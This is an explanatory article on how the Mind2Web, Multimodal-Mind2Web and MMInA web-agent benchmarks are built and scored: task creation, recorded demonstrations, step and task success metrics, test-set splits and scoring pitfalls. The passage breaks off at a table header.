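# Success-rate benchmarks for web navigation agents: how Mind2Web and MMInA are built and scored, and what their numbers show

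## What a web navigation benchmark tests

A web agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that reads web pages and acts on them to fulfil a written request, such as finding a flight or filling in a form. A web navigation benchmark is a fixed collection of these requests and a rule for scoring how well an agent carries them out. The main result is usually a success rate, the percentage of attempts that passed. Researchers use these figures to compare language models and to judge how close agents are to doing useful work on the web unaided.

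*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) presents 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, each with a recording of a person completing it. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) pairs Mind2Web's saved pages with screenshots, and the result was released as Multimodal-Mind2Web. *MMInA* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,050 tasks that an agent carries out in a working browser. About half of these tasks span several websites.

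### One request from start to finish

Zheng and colleagues use the example request "Rent a truck with the lowest rate", made on a rental company's website. The agent starts with the request and the site's opening page. It reads the page and names one action, such as typing a pick-up date into a field. A test program carries out the action in the browser, the site responds, and the agent receives the updated page. Each such turn is called a step. In the next step, the agent might click a button labelled "Find Your Truck", which brings up a list of vehicles. It then has to sort the list or read through it to find the lowest rate, because an agent that takes the first truck may fail the request even though it operated the site correctly.

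At every step the agent works from the request, the current page and the list of its own earlier actions. In symbols:

a_t = π(s_t, T, {a_1, …, a_{t−1}})

Here T is the request, s_t is the page at step t, and π is the procedure by which the agent uses both to choose its next action, a_t. An action consists of an element on the page, an operation (click, type, or select from a menu) and, if the operation needs one, a value such as the date. The agent never sees the whole site at once, so it must open pages to find information such as prices.

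In a working browser, the agent must also decide when to stop. Koh, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *VisualWebArena*, provide the action `stop [answer]`, which ends the run and submits an answer if the task requires one. Agents sometimes stop too early and sometimes fail to stop when they should. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, found that an agent trained partly by imitation sometimes pressed "Submit" before ticking all the required boxes, and at other times repeatedly ticked and unticked the same box. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, told GPT-4 to stop if a task looked impossible, and it gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that were possible. Because a confused agent can continue indefinitely, test programs also impose a step limit. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, allowed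 15 steps and counted anything longer as a failure.

### How the page reaches the agent

An agent receives a web page as HTML, an accessibility tree, a screenshot, or some combination of these. HTML is the source code from which the browser builds the page, and it contains much that visitors never see. The accessibility tree is an outline that browsers maintain for screen readers and other assistive software. It lists the page's elements with their type and text, and benchmark programs add a number to each. The screenshot is a picture of the page as a human visitor sees it. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows all three side by side for an early Wikipedia home page, where a tagged line of HTML becomes `[8] link 'Home', clickable, visible` in the tree.

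On modern pages the difference in length is much greater. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a single form field, "Total Weight (kg)", that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of accessibility tree. Zheng and colleagues measured one page at 186,490 tokens as HTML and 1,445 as a screenshot (tokens are the units into which a language model's input is divided).

The shorter forms lose information, though. A plain screenshot has no element numbers, so the agent needs another way to specify where to click. The quality of the accessibility tree depends on the labels that the site's developers add, and *Building Browser Agents* notes that many commercial sites do not fully meet the accessibility guidelines. Designers therefore combine the forms. Koh and colleagues draw a numbered box around every clickable element in the screenshot. Tian and colleagues supply the tree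 along with the page's images, with each image labelled with its element number.

Enomoto and colleagues tested whether shorter inputs are better, as researchers had mostly assumed for some years. They gave models the same 330 tasks from WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks, with each page supplied as either an accessibility tree or HTML. The tree averaged about 6,700 tokens per step and the HTML about 56,700. GPT-5.1, at its high reasoning setting, completed 55.8% of the tasks with the tree and 73.3% with the HTML. The smaller open model gpt-oss-20b completed 46.4% with the tree and 27.6% with the HTML. The HTML also carried layout information, which may account for part of GPT-5.1's gain. A success rate therefore depends on both the model and the form in which it receives pages, and a comparison between two models means little if that form differs.

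### Grounding, and why large pages are hard

An agent may correctly say it should click "Find Your Truck" and then click something else. Researchers use the term "grounding" for turning an action described in words into the exact page element to act on.

To measure how much goes wrong there, Zheng and colleagues split the agent's work in two. GPT-4V, a model that takes images as input, described the next action from a screenshot, and a separate procedure then located the element. They tried three automatic procedures:

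- The model named the element's type and text, and a search matched these against the HTML. On a sample of 30 tasks, 16.1% of steps came out right.
- The model picked from numbered boxes drawn on the screenshot (20.3%).
- The model chose from a list of candidate elements written out as text (39.1%).

When human annotators read the model's description and found the element it meant, the figure rose to 61.9%. Even the best automatic method lost more than a third of the steps that were correct with human matching. The sample is small and GPT-4V is an old model, so the size of the gap is surely out of date. But a wrong click can still come from either a bad plan or a good plan matched to the wrong element, and the score alone does not distinguish the two.

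Much of the difficulty comes from the number of elements on each page. Deng and colleagues count an average of 1,135 per page in Mind2Web, against 28 and 38 in two earlier benchmarks with simplified pages. Removing invisible and meaningless elements still leaves 580. Many of these resemble one another, and Zheng and colleagues show a page on which several "Schedule" buttons have identical HTML, so no textual description can tell them apart. Other elements have no text, or their label is in a neighbouring element.

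Language models in 2023 could not process pages of this size at a reasonable cost. Deng and colleagues had a small model rank the elements and passed only the top 50 to a larger one. In one step in nine to one step in seven, depending on the test set, the right element was not among the 50, so the larger model could not choose it. Today's models accept far longer inputs, but length still causes errors. In tests by Enomoto and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b referred to non-existent element numbers much more often when it received full HTML.

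### Recorded demonstrations and working browsers

Benchmarks evaluate agents in two basic ways. Offline evaluation, which Mind2Web and Multimodal-Mind2Web use, relies on saved pages and a reference trace, the recorded sequence of actions with which a human annotator completed the task. If an annotator has demonstrated the truck request, for example, the test program gives the agent the first saved page and compares the agent's proposed action with the annotator's. The program does not carry out the proposed action. It then gives the agent the second saved page, whatever the agent proposed, along with the annotator's earlier actions as the history.

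Scoring agents against a recorded path means that every agent faces the same pages, the tests can cover many websites, no agent places a real order by accident, and a failure points to a particular step. But if the annotator sorted the list by price and the agent chooses a price filter instead, the agent's step counts as wrong even though it would have worked. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They accept equivalent elements on the same page, but a different route to the same result still fails.

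That bias lowers scores, but other biases raise them. An agent that makes a mistake at step two still receives the correct page at step three, so it never has to notice or repair the mistake. It also never has to decide when to stop, because the recording ends on its own. An offline score is therefore not a lower bound on what an agent can do in a browser.

Online evaluation lets the agent act in a working browser and judges what it achieves. The judge can be a person, a language model, or a program that inspects the site. In one task from Zhou and colleagues, the agent must ask on a forum whether one needs a car in New York. A program then finds the latest post and checks whether it is in the right forum and contains the right words. The agent can take any route to that result, and getting lost, recovering and stopping too early all affect the score.

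An outcome check covers only what its author thought to check. For example, a program that checks only the vehicle and the price of a truck rental would pass an agent that had also added unwanted insurance. A right answer also doesn't prove that the agent navigated the site. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a simple agent that searched Google and opened one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of tasks from WebVoyager, a widely used benchmark on live websites.

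Online tests can use either self-hosted copies of websites or live ones. With copies, researchers can reset everything between tasks and read the database afterwards, but modern sites are laborious to copy, so these benchmarks cover few of them. Live websites are more realistic, but they change and block automated visitors. When Xue and colleagues re-examined 650 Mind2Web tasks, 47% had become invalid or had outdated traces. Live sites also have real customers, so researchers must restrict what the agent does. Zheng and colleagues prohibited logins and final submissions in their live tests, so an agent handling a truck request could get only as far as the last page before the booking.

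### From MiniWoB++ to MMInA

The first of these benchmarks, *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017), had agents complete web tasks with keyboard and mouse actions. Liu and colleagues built on it in 2018 with MiniWoB++, a set of miniature pages, 160 by 210 pixels, with a reward of +1 or −1 at the end of each attempt. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulated an online shop with 1.18 million real products and scored the agent automatically on the item it bought. Mind2Web moved to real websites in 2023, but used static snapshots of them. WebArena, from the same year, used working sites again, with 812 tasks on self-hosted copies. VisualWebArena added 910 tasks that require an understanding of images. MMInA followed with tasks that each span several websites, most of them live.

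*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), the newest benchmark in the line, returns to self-hosting. It uses 20 web applications built for the study, some with audio and video, and reports that the best agents complete 62.3% of 300 tasks. The best GPT-4 agent in the original WebArena study completed 14.41%. Because the tasks differ, comparing the two scores does not measure improvement, but the agents that scored low in the 2023 and 2024 papers were clearly well behind the current ones.

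### Several quantities called success rate

These papers all report success rates, but they do not all count the same thing. Mind2Web reports a step success rate, the share of single steps that match the recording, and a task success rate, the share of tasks in which every step matches. Its largest fine-tuned model got 52.0% of steps and 5.2% of whole tasks right on the same test set.

MMInA adds an intermediate unit, the hop, which is the part of a task that the agent completes on one website. In tasks of two to four hops, GPT-4V passed 21.23% of the hops and completed 3.03% of the tasks. Over the whole benchmark, it passed 13.89% of the hops and completed 21.77% of the tasks. The overall task rate is higher than the hop rate because single-hop tasks, which are the ones the model can do, make up about half of all tasks but a much smaller share of all hops. WebShop also uses a score that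 gives partial credit. The best agent there averaged 62.4 points out of 100 but bought a fully satisfactory product 28.7% of the time.

A task success rate is the share of tasks in which an agent succeeds, but benchmarks differ in what they count as a success. Mind2Web counts a task only if the agent's action matches the annotator's at every step. WebArena counts it if the agent gives the right answer or leaves the site in the right state, whatever actions it took to get there.

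## How Mind2Web and Multimodal-Mind2Web were built

Mind2Web scores an agent against a single recorded path for each task, so its results depend on who wrote the tasks and how people recorded the paths. Deng and colleagues at Ohio State University built the dataset in four stages. They chose the websites, hired crowdworkers to propose tasks and then to demonstrate them, and checked every demonstration.

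### Choosing websites and proposing tasks

The team divided five broad domains (Travel, Shopping, Service, Entertainment and Information) into 31 narrower ones, such as airlines and restaurants. For each narrower domain, they picked three to five representative sites by hand, using US popularity rankings from Similarweb, a traffic-measurement service. This gave 137 websites, most of them in English. They included only sites that their recording tool could open without access problems, which ruled out sites that blocked automated browsers.

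The tasks came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Applicants needed at least 1,000 approved jobs and an approval rate above 98%, and they had to pass a questionnaire and some trial demonstrations. A worker picked a website and proposed up to five tasks for it. Each task had to require several interactions and state a goal without spelling out the steps.

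To give the workers ideas, Deng and colleagues had ChatGPT write 50 sample tasks per website and showed each worker ten of them at random. The prompt asked for practical daily tasks with made-up names, dates and constraints. Some samples didn't make sense. One for American Airlines, for example, asks for a one-way flight with a return date. The researchers told workers not to copy the samples and rejected proposals that came too close. They stopped offering a website once it had about 20 tasks. The first author read all the proposals and chose which to accept.

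The tasks are therefore plausible uses of each site, imagined by experienced crowdworkers with some prompting from a language model, rather than a sample of what visitors actually do there. They are also fairly small. The researchers paid $0.80 for each task that made it into the dataset and aimed for $10.10 an hour, which allows a little under five minutes per task.

### Recording a demonstration

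The workers demonstrated the tasks they had proposed, using a tool built on Playwright, a library for controlling a browser from a program. The tool showed the browser in one window and a control panel in another. Workers first practised the task unrecorded, closing pop-up windows and solving any CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, so that neither would appear during the recording. They then went back to the home page, reset anything they had changed, and started recording.

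Workers recorded each action through the tool. When a worker clicked an element on the page, the tool blocked the click and highlighted the element instead. The worker then chose an operation in the control panel, and the tool performed it in the browser. This procedure tied every recorded action to one element and one operation.

The panel offered six operations, and the dataset reduces them to three:

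| Worker's choice | What the tool did in the browser | What the dataset records |
|---|---|---|
| Click | Clicked the element | Click |
| Click, on a drop-down list | Asked which option to choose, then chose it | Select, with the option |
| Type | Asked for the text, then typed it | Type, with the text |
| Hover | Rested the pointer on the element | Click |
| Press Enter | Pressed the key | Click |
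| Click (Fake) | Nothing | Click |
| Ignore | Nothing | No action |

Workers chose Ignore when they had selected the wrong element. Deng and colleagues merged Hover and Press Enter into Click to avoid ambiguity, which does little harm when scoring on saved pages. On a working site, the three can have different effects. Hovering over a menu heading, for example, may open the menu, whereas clicking it would load a new page. When Zheng and colleagues later ran their own agent on live websites, they added Press Enter as an action.

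Workers used Click (Fake) for actions that would have affected real users of the websites, such as posting a comment or scheduling an appointment. The worker marked the button, and the tool logged a click without performing it. The recording of a booking therefore includes the click but no confirmation page.

Deng and colleagues suggest that an agent which predicts Click (Fake) could ask its user for confirmation. The published data are of little use for training an agent to do this. The dataset page of the OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State group that released Mind2Web, lists click, type and select as the operation types. A second field preserves the original Hover and Enter labels, but the page lists no separate label for fake clicks.

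### Checking and editing

An author then reviewed each of the 2,411 demonstrations and passed doubtful cases to the first author. The researchers discarded 61 and kept 2,350. In 187 of the remaining tasks, they deleted unnecessary steps, such as closing an advertisement. In 390, about one in six, they rewrote the description to fit the recorded actions.

Rewriting the requests makes the benchmark fairer. If a worker filtered a list of shoes by colour although the request mentioned no colour, no agent could have predicted that step. Adding the colour to the request makes the step predictable, but it means some requests are now worded around one particular path through the site. Mind2Web also made the start and end of tasks consistent. It cut login steps unless the task description included them, and it allowed a request to find an item to end at the search results if the request did not involve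 opening an item.

The remaining recordings are clean, rehearsed demonstrations. Reference traces have to be clean, because otherwise a worker's stray click would count as the right answer. But this means the recordings give an agent little or no material on handling pop-ups or recovering from mistakes. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this gap for pop-ups and CAPTCHAs. The dataset also contains no deliberately impossible tasks, because a worker demonstrated every one.

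### One task in the dataset

Each entry consists of a task description, a sequence of actions and the saved pages on which the worker performed them. One request is for a minivan in Brooklyn from April 5th to April 8th, for a renter aged 22. Its first three actions, with the labels slightly shortened, are:

- `[searchbox] Pick-up & Return Location -> TYPE: Brooklyn`
- `[option] Brooklyn, NY, US -> CLICK`
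- `[button] Pick-up date 03/19/2023 -> CLICK`

Entering the location takes two steps because the site offers suggestions as the worker types, and the worker has to click one of them. An agent that types the full address without clicking a suggestion skips a recorded step. The date in the third line was already selected on the saved page, presumably because the worker made the recording around then. The average task in Mind2Web has 7.3 actions, and one sample task in the paper takes 14.

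Later steps in a task often depend on page layout. *Dual-View Visual Contextualization for Web Navigation* (Kil, Song and colleagues, 2024) shows the recording of a truck rental task in which the user wants the cheapest truck for four people from JFK airport. At the eighth step, the page has a checkbox labelled "4+" and a button labelled "Extra 4". A person can tell that the checkbox is correct because it is near "Number of passengers". At the ninth step, there are two identical "Select" buttons, and only the prices beside them show which to click. In the HTML, the price and the button may be far apart.

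Deng and colleagues saved a self-contained archive of each page, a snapshot of its structure with layout and style information, a log of the network traffic, and a trace of the whole recording session. They hoped the network log would let later researchers replay and explore parts of a site, which a plain snapshot does not allow.

For ordinary use, the dataset supplies each step with the raw HTML, a cleaned version, and lists of correct and incorrect elements. The cleaning program occasionally removes a correct element, though it keeps 94.7% of them in the training data. The OSU NLP Group notes that the list of correct elements can therefore be empty, although the raw HTML always contains the original element. An agent that works only from the cleaned page cannot succeed on such a step.

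### Three test sets

Deng and colleagues used 1,009 tasks for training and split the other 1,341 into three test sets, which differ in how much of their material an agent could have seen in training.

- Cross-Task has 252 tasks on 69 websites that also appear in the training set. The researchers drew these tasks at random. They show whether an agent that has trained on a site can handle a new request there.
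- Cross-Website has 177 tasks on 10 websites that are absent from the training set, although other sites in the same broad domains are present. An agent might have trained on several airlines, say, and now face another one.
- Cross-Domain has 912 tasks and covers the whole of the Information and Service domains. An agent trained on travel, shopping and entertainment sites has to cope with an unfamiliar kind of website.

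(The paper gives 73 websites for Cross-Domain and another 73 for training, which together exceed the total of 137. The Cross-Domain figure is probably a slip, since Zheng and colleagues later counted 53 websites in their version of that set.)

The weak point of Cross-Task is that requests made on the same website can be very similar, so a good score may be partly due to near-copies in the training data. *AdaptAgent* (2024) rebuilt the split to reduce this overlap. It pooled the training and Cross-Task tasks and computed the Jaccard similarity of every pair on the same website (the number of items the two have in common divided by the number found in either). It then moved the tasks that least resembled any other into a new test set of the same size.

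Some evidence suggests that the three test sets are increasingly far from the training data. *SYNAPSE* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023), from a separate group in Singapore, describes an agent that looks up the most similar training tasks and uses them as examples. The average distance between a test task and its retrieved examples was 17.0 for Cross-Task, 24.3 for Cross-Website and 32.9 for Cross-Domain. Part of this increase comes from the method, which compares task descriptions along with website names and domains, which differ by design. But the examples were also less useful on Cross-Domain, where they raised GPT-3.5's step success rate by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 on Cross-Task and 1.5 on Cross-Website.

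The largest model that Deng and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) on the Mind2Web recordings got 52.0% of steps right on Cross-Task, 38.9% on Cross-Website and 39.6% on Cross-Domain. Its score fell by about 13 points on unfamiliar websites, but no further on unfamiliar domains. The researchers concluded that the difficulty comes mainly from differences in site design, and much less from subject matter. This seems right, but Cross-Domain tasks are also shorter on average and may be simpler in other ways, which could offset the difficulty of an unfamiliar domain.

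The distinction between the three sets means less for a model that has not trained on Mind2Web. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4V on 30 tasks from each set, with people doing the grounding, and it got 61.9%, 65.0% and 62.1% of steps right. GPT-4V had not "seen" any of the websites in the sense that Deng and colleagues intended, but any of them may have been in its general training data. For such a model, the sets are three different samples of websites, and similar scores across them do not show that it generalises from familiar sites to new ones.

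### Adding screenshots

The first Mind2Web agents read pages only as text. The screenshots were in a raw collection of about 300 GB, which few people would want to download. To make Multimodal-Mind2Web, Zheng and colleagues took the screenshot for each HTML page from this collection and reorganised the data so that each entry is a single step of a task instead of a whole task. An entry contains the screenshot, both versions of the HTML, the task description, the recorded action and the lists of correct and incorrect elements.

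People then checked that each page in the test sets had rendered correctly and that the element to act on was visible. The *Multimodal-Mind2Web* dataset page describes this check for the test sets only, and warns that the training set may include badly rendered images. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a model that received the screenshot as well as text, and it got 47.0% of Cross-Task steps right, while a text-only model got 53.5%. They give the badly rendered training images as one possible reason for the lower score, but they also suspect that the model's image component was poor at fine detail, so the faulty images may not be the main cause.

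All 1,009 training tasks remain in the new version, but the test sets lost about a quarter of their tasks:

| Set | Tasks, Mind2Web | Tasks, Multimodal | Steps, Mind2Web | Steps, Multimodal | Actions per task, Mind2Web | Actions per task, Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Task | 252 | 177 | 2,094 | 1,339 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Cross-Website | 177 | 142 | 1,373 | 1,019 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Cross-Domain | 912 | 694 | 5,911 | 4,060 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

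The averages for Mind2Web are Kil and colleagues' step counts for the original test sets divided by the number of tasks. The average task became shorter in all three sets. Altogether, 328 tasks and 2,960 steps are missing, or about nine steps per missing task, compared with a little over six per remaining task. This is what we would expect if a single bad page ruled out a whole task, because longer tasks have more pages that could be bad.

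### Why the two versions give different scores

The shorter tasks affect the task success rate most, because one wrong step fails the whole task. An agent that gets 90% of steps right, with independent errors, would complete about 42% of tasks with 8.3 steps and about 45% of tasks with 7.6 steps, a three-point gain due only to task length.

Step success rates move too, though not always upwards. Both research teams fine-tuned the same text-only model, Flan-T5-XL, and tested it on their own version:

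| Flan-T5-XL, step success rate | Mind2Web | Multimodal-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-Task | 52.0% | 53.5% |
| Cross-Website | 38.9% | 41.1% |
| Cross-Domain | 39.6% | 38.9% |

The separate training runs may explain some of this. Deng and colleagues measured one source of chance variation, the random grouping of elements into multiple-choice questions, and found that it shifted this model's results by less than a point. Whatever the cause, an agent that scores two points higher on Multimodal-Mind2Web than an older agent did on Mind2Web is not necessarily better.

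Agents tested on the newer version usually also receive the screenshot, so a comparison across versions reflects changes in both the tasks and the input. The OSU NLP Group kept the original test sets off its public dataset page to reduce the risk that they would end up in models' training data, but the multimodal release includes the test sets alongside the training set. Recent models could therefore have seen the answers, although nothing here shows that any particular model did.

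Two scores on Multimodal-Mind2Web may cover different steps. In *Why Generate a Click?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) use the benchmark's three test sets, but their main results cover 6,046 of the 6,418 steps. They leave out the other 372 because their set-up could not display the correct element. They also crop each screenshot to a window that always contains the correct element, and mark at most 64 elements for the agent to choose from. Deng and colleagues' agent had a harder task, with hundreds of elements on each page.

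The omitted steps alone noticeably affect the score. The larger of the two models that Gan and colleagues trained got 50.4% of the Cross-Task steps right when it wrote out its actions as text, but that figure covers only 1,253 of the full set's 1,339 steps. Counting the 86 missing steps as failures would lower the score to about 47%.

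## How predictions are scored against a recorded demonstration

At each step of a recorded task, the test program checks which page element the agent chose and what it proposed to do with it. Mind2Web builds four metrics from these two checks, three for single steps and one for whole tasks.

### The four metrics

Element accuracy is the share of steps in which the agent picks one of the accepted elements.

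Operation F1 measures how far the words of the agent's operation overlap with those of the recorded one. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), which uses Mind2Web to test a way for agents to learn from experience, gives the calculation. Let A be the set of words in the agent's operation, including any text it types, and B the same set for the recording. Then:

P = |A ∩ B| / |A|

R = |A ∩ B| / |B|

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

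P (precision) is the share of the agent's words that appear in the recording, and R (recall) is the share of the recording's words that the agent produced. In the minivan task from the previous section, the annotator typed "Brooklyn" into the location box, so B is {type, Brooklyn}. An agent that types "Brooklyn NY" has P = 2/3 and R = 1, which gives an F1 of 0.8. A click has no text, so its F1 is either 1 or 0.

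The step success rate is the share of steps at which the element is accepted and F1 equals 1. The "Brooklyn NY" step therefore fails, although the website would probably have suggested the same location. The task success rate is the share of tasks in which every step succeeds. If S_t is 1 for a successful step and 0 for a failed one, a task of n steps scores:

S_1 × S_2 × … × S_n

Operation F1 alone is not very informative, because most recorded operations are clicks. In the version of the three test sets that Gan and colleagues use, 4,990 of the 6,046 steps are clicks, so an agent that always answered "click" would score about 83%. LLaVA-1.5, an early open model that Zheng and colleagues tested, had an operation F1 of 65.6% on Cross-Task but picked the right element in only 9.7% of steps.

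Steps that involve text are harder because the agent must get both the element and the exact words right. The smaller of Gan and colleagues' two models got 45.8% of clicks right on Cross-Website, but only 24.2% of typing steps and 14.8% of menu selections.

### Correct history at every step

Suppose the agent types "Bronx" in the minivan task. That step fails. At the next step, the test program gives the agent the saved page on which the site is suggesting locations for "Brooklyn", along with a history in which the first action was typing "Brooklyn". With asterisks for whatever comes from the recording, the agent's prediction at step t is:

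â_t = π(s*_t, T, {a*_1, …, a*_{t−1}})

This is the formula from the first section, except that the page and the earlier actions come from the annotator's demonstration. The step success rate therefore measures how often an agent picks the right next action when all the earlier actions were correct.

The supplied history can also contain hints. In a flight search example from Deng and colleagues, the annotator typed "SPRINGFIELD", clicked the matching suggestion, and then typed "AUSTIN". The history up to that point shows that the site requires a click on a suggestion after typing. An agent working alone would have had to find this out.

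Supplying the history doesn't raise the task success rate in the same way. A task counts as a success only if the agent is right at every step, and in that case the supplied history is essentially the one the agent would have produced.

### Which elements count as right

Web pages are built from nested elements, so clicking different elements can have the same effect. A button, for example, may contain a separate element for its text. If scoring accepted only the exact element the annotator clicked, it would mark many correct clicks as wrong.

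Deng and colleagues start from the element the annotator selected and move outwards through the elements that contain it until they reach the nearest clickable one, which may be the original element itself. They count a prediction as correct if it picks that clickable element or any of its visible descendants within its area on the page. They manually checked 100 cases in which the rule had found an outer element and judged the method valid.

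The rule covers only elements nested in the same clickable element. If a page of search results has both a "next" arrow and a link to page 2, and the annotator used the arrow, choosing the link counts as wrong.

### Averaging by task

Deng and colleagues average the three step metrics within each task and then across tasks. If an agent gets both steps right in a two-step task and five right in a ten-step task, its step success rate is the average of 100% and 50%, or 75%. Pooling all the steps would give 7 out of 12, or 58%.

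A step in a short task therefore counts for more than a step in a long one, which helps agents that do better on short tasks. Gan and colleagues' larger model had a Cross-Task score of about 47% in the previous section, where all steps were pooled and omitted ones counted as failures. Averaged by task, its score is 49.3%. That difference of about two points is as large as many of the improvements that papers report, so scores from two papers are comparable only if both average in the same way.

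### The 50-element shortlist

Many Mind2Web scores also depend on the shortlist mentioned in the first section. MindAct, the agent that Deng and colleagues built, produces this shortlist in the first of its two stages. A small language model with 86 million parameters scores every element on the page against the request and the earlier actions. The score is based on the element's type, text and main attributes, along with the text of the elements directly around it. The 50 highest-scoring elements go on to the second stage.

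A larger model then chooses among them in rounds of multiple-choice questions. Each question lists up to five elements and a "none of the above" option, so the first round has ten questions. The elements chosen in one round go into the next until one is left or the model has rejected them all. The model also names the operation and any text to type.

Multiple choice worked much better than having the model write out the target element. With Flan-T5-Base, the smallest version tested of an open language model from Google, step success on Cross-Task was 41.0% with multiple choice and 17.5% without. But GPT-3.5 often chose the "none" option incorrectly, on the grounds that the task could not be finished on the current page. Most tasks do span several pages, but the question was only about the next action.

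The shortlist also limits the score. It contained the right element at 88.9% of steps on Cross-Task, 85.3% on Cross-Website and 85.7% on Cross-Domain. No choice can be correct at the remaining steps, and *Beyond Self-Reflection* explains that the evaluation gives them zero. An agent that chose the right element whenever the shortlist contained it would therefore fail at 11% to 15% of steps. If those failures were independent of one another, it would complete only about 38% of tasks with 8.3 steps, the average length on Cross-Task.

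MindAct scored well below this limit. With Flan-T5-XL, the largest version tested, it picked the right element in 55.1% of Cross-Task steps, or about 62% of the steps where the right element was among the candidates. Most of its errors therefore came from the second stage. The limit matters more for stronger agents, but it does not apply to agents that choose from the full page or point to a position on a screenshot.

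The shortlist raises some agents' scores overall. In *ScribeAgent*, Shen, Jain and colleagues (2024) trained models on workflows recorded by users of Scribe, a program for making step-by-step guides. They did not train on Mind2Web. Their larger, 32-billion-parameter model got 35.6% of Cross-Task steps right when it named an element directly from the page. They then went down the ranked shortlist to the first element that contained the model's choice, and submitted that element instead. This raised step success to 51.2% without changing the model.

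### From steps to whole tasks

Flan-T5-XL got 52.0% of Cross-Task steps right. If every step had the same independent chance of success, the share of tasks completed at Mind2Web's average length of 7.3 steps would be:

0.520^7.3 ≈ 0.008, or 0.8%

Using the Cross-Task average of 8.3 steps would lower this to 0.4%, but Mind2Web reports 5.2%, or 13 of the 252 tasks. The calculation gives too low a figure because it assumes all tasks are equally long and errors are spread evenly over them.

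Task length alone could explain most of the gap. Zheng and colleagues grouped a sample of 90 tasks, which they also ran on live websites, by number of recorded actions. Of these, 37 had one to four actions, 35 had five to nine, and 18 had ten to eighteen. If typical tasks in these groups had 3, 7 and 13 steps, an agent that got each step right 52.0% of the time would complete 14.1%, 1.0% and 0.02% of them, or 6.2% of the whole sample. If the short tasks had four steps instead of three, the overall rate would be 3.4%. In both cases, almost all the completed tasks would be short.

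Errors may also cluster, so that an agent gets nearly every step right on some tasks and many wrong on others. Suppose every task has 7.3 steps, and the agent gets 90% of steps right in one task out of ten and 47.8% in the rest. The average is still 52.0%, but the agent now completes 5.0% of the tasks.

Steps differ in difficulty. Gan and colleagues added a small component to their model to estimate its confidence in each decision. On the Cross-Task steps where confidence was high, the smaller model got 68.4% right when writing out its actions, compared with 32.7% on the others. This variation in difficulty raises the task success rate only if the easy steps tend to fall in the same tasks. If every task had the same mix of easy and hard steps, the hard ones would still cause most tasks to fail.

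*ScribeAgent* reports that its larger model, given the shortlist, got 51.2% of Cross-Task steps right, almost the same as Flan-T5-XL, but did not complete a single task. One likely reason is that the ScribeAgent model was trained on recordings in which people click a text field before typing in it, whereas Mind2Web records only the typing. The extra clicks would affect a modest share of steps but cause at least one error in most tasks that involve typing.

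### Why many papers report only steps

Zheng and colleagues left the task success rate out of their main offline results. They considered it too strict because it gives an agent no room to explore or correct an error, and they measured whole tasks on live websites instead. Many later papers on screenshot agents also leave it out. Gan and colleagues report the three step-level metrics on Multimodal-Mind2Web, and *GUICrafter* (2026) reports them for its own agent on Mind2Web.

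Papers that use the original text version are more likely to report all four metrics. *SKILL.nb* (2026), which tests a way of storing reusable workflows for agents, is a recent example. It notes that task success remains low for every method it compares.

Another reason to be wary of the task success rate is that it often depends on a handful of tasks. Flan-T5-Large completed 18 Cross-Task tasks (7.1%) and the larger Flan-T5-XL completed 13 (5.2%), although the larger model got more steps right. Deng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 tasks per test set to save money, so its task success rate of 2.0% represents one completed task.

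Small samples affect step scores as well. Flan-T5-Large got 37.3% of steps right on all 912 Cross-Domain tasks, but 27.6% on the 50 given to GPT-4. This 9.7-point difference from the choice of tasks is larger than many of the differences between models.

Still, something is lost when papers drop the task success rate. Without it, ScribeAgent and Flan-T5-XL would look equally good on Cross-Task.

### Correct actions marked wrong

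An action that would have worked can count as a failure because it differs from the recording. Shen and colleagues found three common causes of ScribeAgent's poor results: the agent chose an element nested inside the accepted one, chose a different element with the same function, or clicked a text field before typing.

Shen and colleagues' complaint about nested elements seems to conflict with the published rule, which accepts visible descendants. This may be because they prepared the HTML in their own way and kept inner elements that are missing from Mind2Web's list. Accepting more nested elements made little difference when the agent used the shortlist, because the matching procedure had already replaced most of them with the outer element.

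For tests without the shortlist, Shen and colleagues relaxed the scoring in all three respects. They accepted nested elements, accepted any element whose type and text matched the correct one, and replaced clicks on text fields with typing. The table gives the larger model's step success rates.

| Scoring of ScribeAgent-Large | Cross-Task | Cross-Website | Cross-Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With shortlist, original rules | 51.2% | 51.3% | 51.2% |
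| With shortlist, more nested elements accepted | 51.3% | 51.9% | 51.4% |
| Without shortlist, original rules | 35.6% | 32.5% | 37.3% |
| Without shortlist, all three changes | 52.0% | 59.8% | 52.9% |

The three changes together also raised the task success rate from zero to 5.7%, 11.8% and 10.8% on the three test sets.

Some of this increase comes from actions that should count as correct. On a working site, clicking a text field before typing in it adds a step but does no harm. But matching elements by type and text can also accept wrong actions. The truck rental recording from the previous section has two identical "Select" buttons, so an agent that chose the expensive truck would pass. The original rules underestimate the agent's rate of acceptable actions and the relaxed ones probably overestimate it, so the true rate is likely in between.

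In *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents*, Röder, Juneja and colleagues (2025) rebuilt SeeAct, an agent by Zheng and colleagues, and ran it with six models on 90 Multimodal-Mind2Web tasks containing 490 actions. They then added alternative correct answers for steps whose order does not matter, which they found by looking for elements that the annotator used at another step of the same task. A shopper looking for black shoes in size 10, for example, can apply either filter first. Accepting the alternatives raised scores by up to 8.3%.

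This method can only find actions that occur somewhere in the recording. To see what else the scoring missed, Röder and colleagues sorted the errors of Gemini 1.5 Pro by hand, using a run on the Cross-Website test set with 168 samples:

| Type of error | Share of errors |
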